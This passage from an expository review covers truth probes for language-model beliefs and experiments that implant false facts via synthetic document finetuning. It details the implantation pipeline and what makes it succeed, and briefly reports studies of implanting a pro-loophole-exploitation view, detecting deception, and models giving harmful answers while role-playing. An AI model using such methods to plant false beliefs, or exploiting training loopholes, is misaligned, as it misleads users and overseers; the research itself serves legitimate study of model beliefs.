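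Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly because decision theory usually defines an agent's credences over a whole system of connected propositions. Coherence also lets an interpreter see the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a probe gave very different readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", nobody could say what the model believed about the two numbers.

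Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the right answers. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either odd or even, so a coherent model would not treat both statements as true. But because this test doesn't check answers against the facts, coherence alone cannot identify belief. The statements that are true in a consistent work of fiction are as coherent as the statements that are true in reality.

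Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked the negation failure through all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's activations. The weights define a direction, and the sum measures how far along it a statement lies. They trained the probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Each probe was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete inversion. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences but scored close to 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, they worked on both.

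Two directions that Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had described in *Truth Is Universal* (2024) help to explain the inversion. Along the general direction, *g*, true statements lie on one side whether or not they contain a negation. Along the other direction, *n*, true affirmative statements lie on one side and true negated statements on the opposite side. In a simplified picture, then, true affirmative statements lie at *g* + *n* and true negated statements at *g* − *n*, with false statements opposite them. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences points along *g* + *n*. Its reading for a true negated sentence is

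(*g* + *n*) · (*g* − *n*) = |*g*|² − |*n*|².

This is negative whenever *n* is longer than *g*, so the probe classifies the true sentence as false. Poulis and colleagues found that *n* accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations in layer 7, and *g* for about 10%. In layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and by the middle layers *g* accounted for more than *n*. The model appears to compute the effect of "not" gradually across layers, so a probe in an early layer reads the activations before that computation is complete.

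This does not fully explain the 2023 results, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers. Their statements were more varied, though, and their probes were neural networks, which can pick up more complicated patterns than linear probes. The model may also have been too weak. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that only more capable models develop consistent truth directions. A comment on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* describes a similar trend among LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

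### Uniformity

A representation is uniform if it encodes truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on cities also works for arithmetic or job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein say a model would fall short of this standard if it used one dimension for all subjects but reversed the direction for some of them. They want uniformity mainly because researchers with good reason to think a representation is uniform could use it to find out what a model believes about a question nobody has settled.

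They acknowledge that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still, in some sense, have beliefs. This makes uniformity the least convincing of the four standards as a condition on belief itself. We accept that people have beliefs about both geography and arithmetic without checking whether their brains store the two in the same format. Uniformity also couldn't identify belief without the other standards, since a model might represent what most people think in the same way for every subject.

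How uniform a representation looks also depends on the method. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that probes for logically complex sentences worked better in later layers. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a representation spread over several layers as highly uniform if researchers had a theory that predicted where to look for each kind of sentence.

Poulis and colleagues tested how well a single direction generalizes across tasks. Probes trained on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", classified statements about cities with an average score of 0.96 in layer 25. This is surprisingly good evidence for uniformity, because the tasks have little in common. But probes trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two, and even worse on sums with three.

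Similar problems arose with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes trained on the same kind of statement about two cities scored only 0.57 on these five-city lists, close to chance, although probes trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore present, but not along the direction that worked for two-city lists.

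It is unclear how much these failures count against uniform beliefs. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' answers, so a probe may have failed because the model had not worked out how many of the cities were German and had no firm belief to find. They tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and no reasoning models, which could write out the count before judging the statement. Longer lists also make longer sentences, and they could not rule out that length affected the results.

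The truth direction also depended on the instructions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before statements about cities, the direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. A model may process a sentence's truth differently when asked to judge it, so tests of uniformity need to keep the task the same. When the instructions asked for a judgment, probes trained on simple sums separated true from false city statements almost perfectly.

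There is some evidence that probes generalize better when trained on varied data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that probes trained on one task transferred poorly to others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have truth directions of varying generality, with boundaries between empirical, logical and fictional truth. This graded picture fits the results better than either one universal direction or a separate direction for every subject.

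### Use

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate how a probe can be accurate without detecting a belief by describing an investor whose uncle gives share tips that are always wrong. The investor reverses every tip and so forecasts prices accurately. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's opinions, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his original tips. Likewise, a probe might compute correct answers from a model's activations even if those answers play no part in what the model does.

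The use standard therefore requires that the model tend to use the representation in a way suitable for a belief when it produces its output. In Herrmann and Levinstein's hypothetical example, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The researcher pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, this is evidence that the representation was guiding its advice.

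Most experiments have used a simpler task. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) describes a typical procedure, in which a model answers yes or no to statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". If a direction represents truth, adding it to the activations for a false statement should change the answer from no to yes, and removing it from the activations for a true statement should change the answer from yes to no.

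*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering switched the labels in almost all cases for models from the LLaMA, SmolLM and Mistral families. Qwen was the exception, though its labels also all switched on one group of datasets. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also describes using steering to switch answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". It compared models before and after post-training, and found that a probe trained on one version classified the activations of the others about equally well. Much of the representation therefore seems to come from pretraining, which could happen if telling truth from falsehood helps a model predict text.

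These results are weaker evidence for use than they seem. The models' task was to say whether a statement was true, so the direction might encode only which of two words was coming next. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested a behaviour further from a true-or-false answer, which was whether a model takes back an answer it has just given. Probes showed that models tended to represent the answers they retracted as incorrect and those they kept as correct, even when this did not match the facts. Steering a model towards treating its answer as correct suppressed retraction, and steering it the other way strongly promoted it. Steering towards incorrect also made the model more likely to produce further information about the subject, such as a person's birthplace, before deciding, which a direction that only selected the word "true" or "false" would probably not do.

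The link between activations and retraction also meets a condition from Jacqueline Harding's 2023 account of representation, that a representation must be able to misrepresent. If a model stands by a wrong answer because it represents the answer as correct, it has a false representation that affects its behavior.

Use is hard to test more broadly because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. Herrmann and Levinstein contrast this with grammar, where changing the representation of "People" from plural to singular should make the model predict "is" instead of "are". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because a model can use the same true belief to inform if it is honest or to mislead if it is deceptive. Meeting the use standard alone also doesn't make a representation belief-like, since representations of a user's mood or the expected length of a reply can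 influence output too.

### One study of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied the four standards together. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, which is the running total of activations that each layer adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. They also used controls, which matter because a probe can sometimes learn its labels from patterns unrelated to the property being tested. A common control is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it predicts those nearly as well, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

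| Standard | How Mendozza and Søgaard tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |

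The results were particularly encouraging for single attention heads. If one head carries much of the information about truth, researchers can alter that head without changing most of the model, which would make it easier to tell what the information does.

The clearest shortfall is the moderate score for coherence, which fits the difficulties other researchers have had with negated and complex sentences. The result for uniformity depends on the diverse training data. A probe trained on many subjects might find a compromise that works for all of them even if the model represents each somewhat differently. It would be stronger evidence of uniformity if a probe trained on one subject succeeded on the others, and the failures Poulis and colleagues found on counting show that this test can be hard to pass.

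Mendozza and Søgaard take their findings to support the claim that language models have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. On that view, a state counts as a belief if it plays a few central parts of belief's functional role, whatever else the system lacks. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the similar position that a model which satisfies a functional definition of belief has a real mental property, though a "lean" one that may lack the experience or the rich connections of human belief. Even if these views are correct, the four standards may not list the right functions.

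### Whether probes need independent evidence from behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues against identifying beliefs by finding a representation and checking it against a list of features. It argues that probes cannot rule out other explanations of the same results, and that researchers need to observe how a model behaves in many circumstances.

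Their main example is acceptance in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, which is narrower than Velleman's. Someone accepts a claim in this sense by treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not they believe it. A defence lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the case, without believing it. Accepted claims guide behaviour, cover many subjects and have to fit together to some degree. If they were also mostly true, a representation of them could meet all four standards.

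Philosophers distinguish belief, which should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, from acceptance, which may vary with the stakes. Lists of true and false sentences vary neither the evidence nor the stakes, so testing a probe on them cannot show whether the probe detects belief or acceptance.

Friedman and Duede add that researchers may look for the wrong concept. Researchers studying a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello got much better results when they labelled pieces as the current player's or the opponent's than when they labelled them as black or white. Similarly, a direction that researchers take to represent truth might be an imperfect measure of something else.

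The objection is right about the existing experiments, but it doesn't show that probes are the wrong tool. A researcher could give a model the same facts before a trivial choice and before a dangerous one, and see whether the probe's reading changed. Friedman and Duede anticipate this proposal and say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself. Even a clear result might be hard to interpret, because on some theories a person's beliefs are fragmented, and different circumstances bring out different ones. A change in the reading could mean either that the model accepted the claim without believing it or that it had separate beliefs for separate situations.

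The stronger form of the objection is that a state inside a model counts as a belief only because of independent facts about behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein partly agree, since a representation with no effect on output fails their use standard. But most tests of use are not independent, because they measure the same true-or-false judgement that the probe learned to predict. The retraction experiment is more independent, and experiments that compare a model's stated beliefs with its decisions are more independent still. Friedman and Duede propose combining internal evidence with stricter tests of behaviour. They cite a similar argument in neuroscience, that understanding the brain requires studying what animals do as well as how their neurons fire.

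Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards also set no requirement for how a model's beliefs should change over time, because philosophers disagree about such requirements and because methods for probing changes in belief were undeveloped. A requirement of this kind would help to answer the objection, since responsiveness to evidence is one of the two features that distinguish belief from acceptance. A representation could be accurate, coherent, uniform and used, and still fail to change when the model reads good evidence against it. Mendozza and Søgaard's results make a good case that large models have states that function in many ways like beliefs, but they do not settle whether those states are beliefs or only acceptances.

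## Implanted false facts and the measurement of belief depth

Friedman and Duede wanted researchers to combine evidence from activations with strict tests of behaviour. One way to do this is to implant a false fact in a model and then look for it in both the model's activations and its behaviour. Slocum and colleagues tried this in October 2025 with 24 false facts, including one about baking a cake at 450°F. They measured how far each implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, which they call belief depth. If a model believes a fact deeply, the fact should turn up in related tasks (generality), survive challenges (robustness) and look like a true statement in the activations (internal representation).

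### From recall to ripple effects

The experiment belongs to a line of research called knowledge editing, which tries to change particular facts in a trained model. Early studies, such as those by Meng and colleagues, mostly used tests of direct recall, which a model could pass by learning one new reply. For instance, after changing the capital of France to Rome, a researcher would ask the model for the capital and check that it answered "Rome".

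Cohen and colleagues (2023) studied ripple effects, the other facts that should change when one fact is edited. One of their edits changed Harriet Tubman's birthplace to Barnstable. Barnstable is in Massachusetts, so a model that had incorporated the edit should also output Massachusetts when asked which state she was born in.

Other ripple effects are harder to specify. In *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues asked how rational belief revision should work in a language model. A one-sentence edit often doesn't settle which other beliefs should change. Suppose an edit says that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, so that doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. This doesn't determine whether the length of the year would change or something else would keep it the same.

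Slocum and colleagues avoided the problem by implanting a whole story for each fact. They used a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with supporting detail and consequences. In the universe context about baking cakes, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. In reality, they preheat the oven to 350°F and use butter at room temperature and a teaspoon or two of vanilla.

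### Three ways to implant a fact

Prompting, the method that takes the least compute, puts the false fact in the model's instructions and doesn't change its weights. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 sets of instructions for each fact, making each set as convincing as it could. Slocum and colleagues kept the set that did best when the model had to choose between the true and false accounts shown side by side.

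Mechanistic editing changes a small part of the model directly. The method they chose, AlphaEdit, treats one layer as a lookup table that returns a value for each key. The key *k* is the activation for a subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", and the value leads the model to an object, such as "350°F". If *W* is the layer's matrix of weights, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ such that

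(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v* and Δ*K* = 0,

where *v* is the value for "450°F" and the columns of *K* are activations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text. The second condition keeps the layer's output on all that other text the same.

AlphaEdit works for replacing one short fact with another, but not for implanting a longer story. The researchers had to break each universe context into single sentences, and many of these made poor edits. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't give a model enough context to connect it with a vote in Kansas. Adding the missing context makes the edit's key less specific to the subject, because the key is the activation at the end of the subject, which also carries information about the words before it. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

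Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model further on text that treats the false fact as true. The pipeline extends one that some of the same researchers published in April 2025, and it runs as follows:

1. A language model reads the universe context and lists types of document that could mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
2. It thinks of specific documents of each type, then writes them, at about 500 tokens each.
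3. It criticises and revises each document once.
4. The researchers put a short tag in front of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They train the target model to predict all this text, as in pretraining, but do not train it to predict the tag.

The usual run had 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. Writing the documents for one fact cost about $80.

The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up its new fact where it isn't relevant. Without them, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval might mention Relyvrio to someone asking about careers in healthcare policy. With the tag, the model learns to bring up the subject mostly when the tag is present.

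In most experiments, the researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They sorted the facts by how plausible they expected the model to find each one. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date at which a model's training text ends.

| Class | Number of facts | Example | What the model has already read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | A great deal of basic science or history that contradicts it |
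| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Some news reports that contradict it |
| After the cutoff | 5 | A rising against the Assad regime failed in December 2024 | Nothing that contradicts it |

The cake fact is in the egregious class. The after-cutoff class tests something slightly different, because the model has no true belief for the false one to replace. Apparently by mistake, the published list of these facts includes a real event, the shooting of two Minnesota legislators in June 2025. Before it was trained on the false facts, the model already leaned towards many of them, because the researchers had picked surprising events and then denied that they took place.

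### Generality

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with three kinds of task. In downstream tasks, the model does work in which the fact matters, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a sample recipe. Questions about causal implications are about a consequence of the fact but don't mention the fact itself, such as which safety rules about temperature a commercial bakery should have. Fermi estimates are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run.

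A second model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each answer with the true and false accounts and judged which one it fitted. The researchers then dropped the ambiguous answers, so a score could be high even when few answers mentioned the false fact. For example, if 12 of 100 maintenance estimates mentioned baking at 450°F, 3 mentioned 350°F, and 85 mentioned no temperature, the score would be 12 out of 15, or 80%. Under the judge's stricter instructions for causal implications, an answer that didn't mention the false fact counted as belief in the true one, so the same 100 answers would score 12%.

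Prompting and SDF did well under both rules, so the choice of rule probably does not explain their success. In downstream tasks, models given a false fact by either method consistently acted on it, except when the fact was in the egregious class. They also applied the facts to questions several inferential steps away. For example, a model given the false fact that gravity follows an inverse-cube law changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest.

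One of the subtle facts shows that an implanted claim can affect a model's answers on indirectly related tasks. In its universe context, a Dr Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that traders unconsciously favour prices related by Fibonacci ratios. When asked how much tuition money certain graduate programmes in finance and psychology bring in, the SDF model gave this discovery as a reason for the programmes' growth. It also cited the research when repairing a trading algorithm and when advising a university on its curriculum. The model edited with AlphaEdit did not mention the discovery in any of the three tasks.

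The models may also score well on generality because SDF makes them more likely to raise the implanted subject. A model that brings up Dr Marconi whenever someone mentions finance would score well without having worked out any consequences. The tag and the web pages reduce this problem, but the trained models still raised their implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did. The bakery questions are better evidence, because a temperature can change a budget only if the model uses it in its reasoning.

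Translated questions are another test of whether a model has only memorised a reply. The synthetic documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers about as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

### Robustness

Prompting and SDF produce similar results on tests of generality but different results when the implanted belief is challenged. The first challenge was a warning that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. The warning only slightly reduced the SDF models' belief in the false facts, but it substantially reduced the prompted models' belief.

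One of the before-cutoff facts was that in August 2022 Kansas voters narrowly passed an amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. In reality they rejected it. Given the warning, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model said that voters had defeated it. The prompted model had evidently kept its earlier knowledge and set it aside while following instructions, much as Bratman's lawyer sets aside doubts about a client.

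To test self-critique, Slocum and colleagues showed each model a passage that agreed with its implanted fact and asked what was false in the passage. SDF models usually missed the falsehood, except when the fact was egregious. Telling a model that a different model had written the passage made it somewhat better at spotting the error.

A model trained on the false inverse-cube law used it when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Researchers would have concluded that the model believed the law if they had tested only recall and use, or that the training had failed if they had tested only critique. Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing" seems to fit this case, because the model is disposed both to calculate with the law and to reject it, depending on how the task is worded.

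The third challenge was a debate in which Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions to change the model's mind. SDF models mostly stood by the false claim and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context, while prompted models often abandoned it. In the published Kansas debate, however, the opponent mainly argued that such a narrow win could not have had such immediate legal effects. That argument is easy to explain away, so the debate is a weaker test than one in which the opponent cited the actual result.

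Longer reasoning had almost no effect either. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six facts from the three classes that contradict its training. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or fixing the exact number of tokens, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Belief stayed about the same up to 1,200 tokens, after which the model only repeated itself. In one case, the model reasoned about cakes for nearly 1,000 tokens and mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but still answered 450°F.

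Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained models to question firmly held beliefs. If so, the low rate reflects how reasoning models work as much as how firmly SDF implanted the fact.

A belief that aims at truth should give way to good evidence, so surviving every challenge does not clearly make a belief better. The researchers found that when a model acting as an agent received the full true account from a web search tool, its belief in the implanted fact fell substantially. But a false account from the same tool shifted the original model's beliefs by a comparable amount for most classes of fact, even when those beliefs were correct. Implanted beliefs were therefore about as easy to overturn as genuine ones, which supports the claim of depth. The result also suggests that these models rely too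 heavily on search results.

A model could still seem robust because it pretends well. To check, the researchers told an ordinary model to pretend that the false account was true. It gave the false answers to direct questions but struggled to keep up the pretence when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. They then tested both models in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. On subtle and before-cutoff facts, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

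These comparisons make pretence an unlikely explanation in most cases, but the underlying difficulty remains. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that SDF beliefs may still be role-play or depend on context. To find out whether the training worked, researchers need essentially the same methods they would use on a belief of unknown origin.

### Internal representation

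The standard probes worked much like those in earlier research on truth. Slocum and colleagues trained them on 200 statements that put a real entity in the right or wrong category, such as a statement that a certain airline is a company or that it is a plant. They then applied the probes to pairs of answers about each implanted fact. A pair counted as a pass for the implanted fact only if the probe got both answers wrong, for example by classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

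Most facts implanted by prompting or SDF passed the standard probe, but the most egregious ones did not. This weakens the case for the probe as a measure of belief, because prompted models drop the same facts under mild pressure. A probe seems to detect what the model currently treats as true, which instructions can change without any lasting effect on the model. Adding the warning about false training during probing lowered scores more for prompted facts than for SDF facts.

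The adversarial probe is a harder test than the standard probe, which trains only on ordinary facts. The adversarial probe also trains on implanted facts labeled with their real truth values, so it can use any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

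The probes detected most of the false facts, including the egregious ones, but missed all the after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts implanted by SDF. The before-cutoff result is more impressive because the model's training data included reports that contradicted those facts. It had no such reports for the after-cutoff facts, so the model may not have represented the truth in any form a probe could detect.

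Slocum and colleagues caution that an implanted fact may look different for reasons unrelated to truth, so the model does not necessarily disbelieve every fact that the probe flagged. The 20 implanted true facts served as a control, because a probe that merely detected synthetic training text would wrongly flag them too. When the researchers left these facts out of the probe's training, the probe flagged more of the before-cutoff facts, so SDF does leave some trace unrelated to truth.

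The control cannot cover every difference between the two sets of documents. The researchers analyzed one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into often interpretable components. Some components responded to false claims and conspiracy theories, as expected. Another responded to "what if" scenarios, which might mean that the model represents implanted facts similarly to hypotheticals. Others responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have relied on this difference to identify facts from those documents.

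Other training leaves similar traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that finetuning on any narrow subject biases a model's activations in ways that reveal the subject. People may also remember where they learned a fact and still believe it. A difference in activations between implanted and ordinary facts is a reason to investigate further, but it is evidence of disbelief only if it also affects what the model does.

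### What makes implantation work

Slocum and colleagues tested which features of the documents matter. They started with a poor set, full of vague passages, contradictions and placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had Claude revise it for one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context and stating the false fact more directly both helped a great deal. Making the documents more realistic helped much less.

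Variety in the training documents mattered especially for generality. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse on tasks that required them to apply the fact. This supports the old complaint that recall tests can miss whether a model has connected a fact to anything else.

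The researchers tested whether the credibility of sources mattered by rewriting the finished documents so that the claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from nobody in particular. All three versions implanted the facts equally well, although earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models learn to trust reliable-looking sources. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered some scores. The cause is unclear, because the drop was largest when the model had to compare two technical accounts, and the rewriting had also made many documents more generic.

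In one version, every document opened with a notice saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice reduced belief in egregious facts but hardly changed belief in the rest, although the model readily identified the documents as false when asked about them. When the training text was instead a set of chats in which the model was instructed to pretend that the false account was true, the belief disappeared once those instructions were removed. The researchers suspect that this training had changed a role rather than the model's ordinary way of answering.

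Training implanted some false facts more successfully than others. Before implanting each fact, the researchers measured the probability the original model gave the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in success between facts on most measures, which suggests that what a model already believes limits what training can make it believe. It also predicted success better than the model's own rating of how plausible the fact was.

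This seems to conflict with Churina and colleagues' finding that familiar facts were the easiest to overturn. The results may differ because the two groups implanted different kinds of false facts. Swapping one capital city for another contradicts little else, whereas an inverse-cube law of gravity contradicts much of physics.

Training on more documents also helps implant a belief. Models usually came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, and egregious facts needed the most. For the more plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents many times instead of using more documents weakened belief only slightly. For one egregious fact, the false claim that programmers habitually write "ignore below" in their code, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000.

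### Later tests and newer models

Slocum and colleagues repeated some of their tests on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models believed the implanted facts at least as strongly as smaller ones. The most capable model they tried, GPT-4.1, was among the easiest to convince. First training models on 40,000 paraphrases of an article describing SDF did not protect them against it.

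Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, reran many of the tests on Qwen3-8B with new facts and 25 SDF models, each trained on a single fact. Their results confirm the contrast between prompting and SDF, though the check is not fully independent because Roger works at Anthropic and helped develop the original pipeline. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. After a user objected twice, it still asserted the fact in only 0.6% of conversations.

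They also measured internal representation in a new way. A Jacobian lens translates activations from the middle of a model into the words that they make more likely in its output. Sutradhar and Roger looked at the top ten words and counted those expressing falsity or confusion, such as "wrong" and "mistaken". These are the average counts at the point where a model had just read a fact in its prompt:

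| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |

The SDF models reacted to their own false facts as the original model reacted to true ones. This is good evidence of belief depth, because nobody had trained the lens on implanted facts. The last row shows that the models still reacted to other falsehoods as false, though less strongly than the original model did.

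Another result suggests that this loss is real. Sutradhar and Roger made up names, such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River, and asked models whether these and other things were real or fictional. The original model gave the made-up things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. After SDF on a single false fact, the average rose to 0.343. The probabilities for real things and for famous fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, changed much less. Implanting one false belief therefore made the models more likely to treat unfamiliar names in general as real, which ordinary learning presumably would not do.

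Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to implant false facts without training a new model for each one. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in the prompt each time, hoping that the model would learn to believe whatever appeared there. With 10,000 training facts, the rate at which Qwen3-8B asserted a new fact without citing its prompt rose from 9% to 86% on simple questions. It maintained the fact through two objections in 47% of conversations, but synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on a single fact worked better under pressure.

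The larger Qwen3.6-27B went along with the fact about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without citing the prompt. Most of its apparent belief was therefore just following the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger expect false beliefs to become harder to install as models get better at detecting conflicts with their existing knowledge, a less optimistic forecast than the one Slocum and colleagues drew from model size.

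*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports a more basic difficulty with SDF. In experiments at Apollo Research, mainly on OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, the models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it in tasks where it should have mattered. The paper offers practical notes, not a controlled replication, and the implanted facts were chosen to influence behaviour in safety tests. Still, it describes a failure of generality in newer models of the kind that distinguishes repeating a fact from believing it.

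They got better results by dropping the tag and sometimes the web pages, and by making the documents resemble the test. If the task was to refactor a TypeScript program, for example, documents about what European regulators want from TypeScript programs worked better than documents about what regulators want in general. Putting the test's own prompts at the front of the training documents worked best, but it damaged some models' ability to hold a conversation. Each of these changes makes success weaker evidence of belief, because a model trained on documents that closely match the test needs to generalise very little to pass.

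The other follow-up work is also cautious. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* replicated some results from the earlier SDF research but argued that the main problem is the measures, because models have a collection of belief-like tendencies more than crisp beliefs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used the same method to implant in Llama 3.3 70B the view that exploiting loopholes in training tasks is compatible with good behaviour. It found that the implanted view did not stop such exploitation from leading to wider misbehaviour.

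## Implanted beliefs that pass the tests without settling the question

A model that convincingly plays someone who believes cakes bake at 450°F will answer like a model that really believes it. It will put the figure in recipes, allow for hotter ovens in a maintenance budget and defend the figure in an argument. High scores for generality and robustness might therefore mean that SDF has taught the model to play a role rather than to hold a belief.

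### Telling a model to pretend

One researcher who replicated part of the early SDF work trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents falsely claiming that honey spoils quickly. The researcher compared it with a second copy without this training, which was only instructed to pretend that the claim was true. Both were tested with multiple-choice questions, open questions and a choice between the true and false claims. The pretending model scored 100% on every test and beat the trained one. Warning the pretending model that it had been finetuned on something false, or telling it the true fact, made almost no difference.

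The tests could still be reliable if researchers use them as intended, just as a pregnancy test is reliable even though someone could fool it by adding hormones to the sample. This defense is reasonable when a researcher asks an ordinary model a plain question, since nobody has told the model to pretend. It is weaker for implanted beliefs, because models sometimes play along when someone states something implausible as fact, and the training documents might have the same effect.

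As a remedy, the researcher proposed implanting beliefs that a model would refuse to fake. Developers train chat models to avoid harm, so a model that is only pretending should stop when a user is about to get hurt, while a model that believed the claim would see no danger. The researcher tried this with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, using questions in which the user clearly meant to drink it. Neither model endorsed the plan often. The pretending model did so more often than the trained model, about 20% of the time, which is the opposite of what the researcher's reasoning implies. But the trained model had also done badly on some of the ordinary tests, so it may never have learned the claim properly.

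If a model gives dangerous advice that makes sense only if the false claim is true, it is less likely to be pretending. A refusal is harder to interpret, because safety training might make a model refuse any request about drinking bleach, whatever it believes. A model can also keep pretending when its answers are harmful. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for example, gave harmful answers in a scenario that it described as fictional in its reasoning. This kind of test also cannot be used for the many beliefs that would hurt nobody if they were false.

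### How role-play scores on the same tests

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, measured how much acknowledged role-play resembled belief. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from the past. For each character, they compared 120 false statements the character would have accepted (for example, that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves) with 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

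Training on 300 answers in character made the model identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but it barely changed a truth probe's readings for the character's false beliefs. These rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average reading for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When a user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model stood by these beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character, so dropping the role does not fully explain the low rate.

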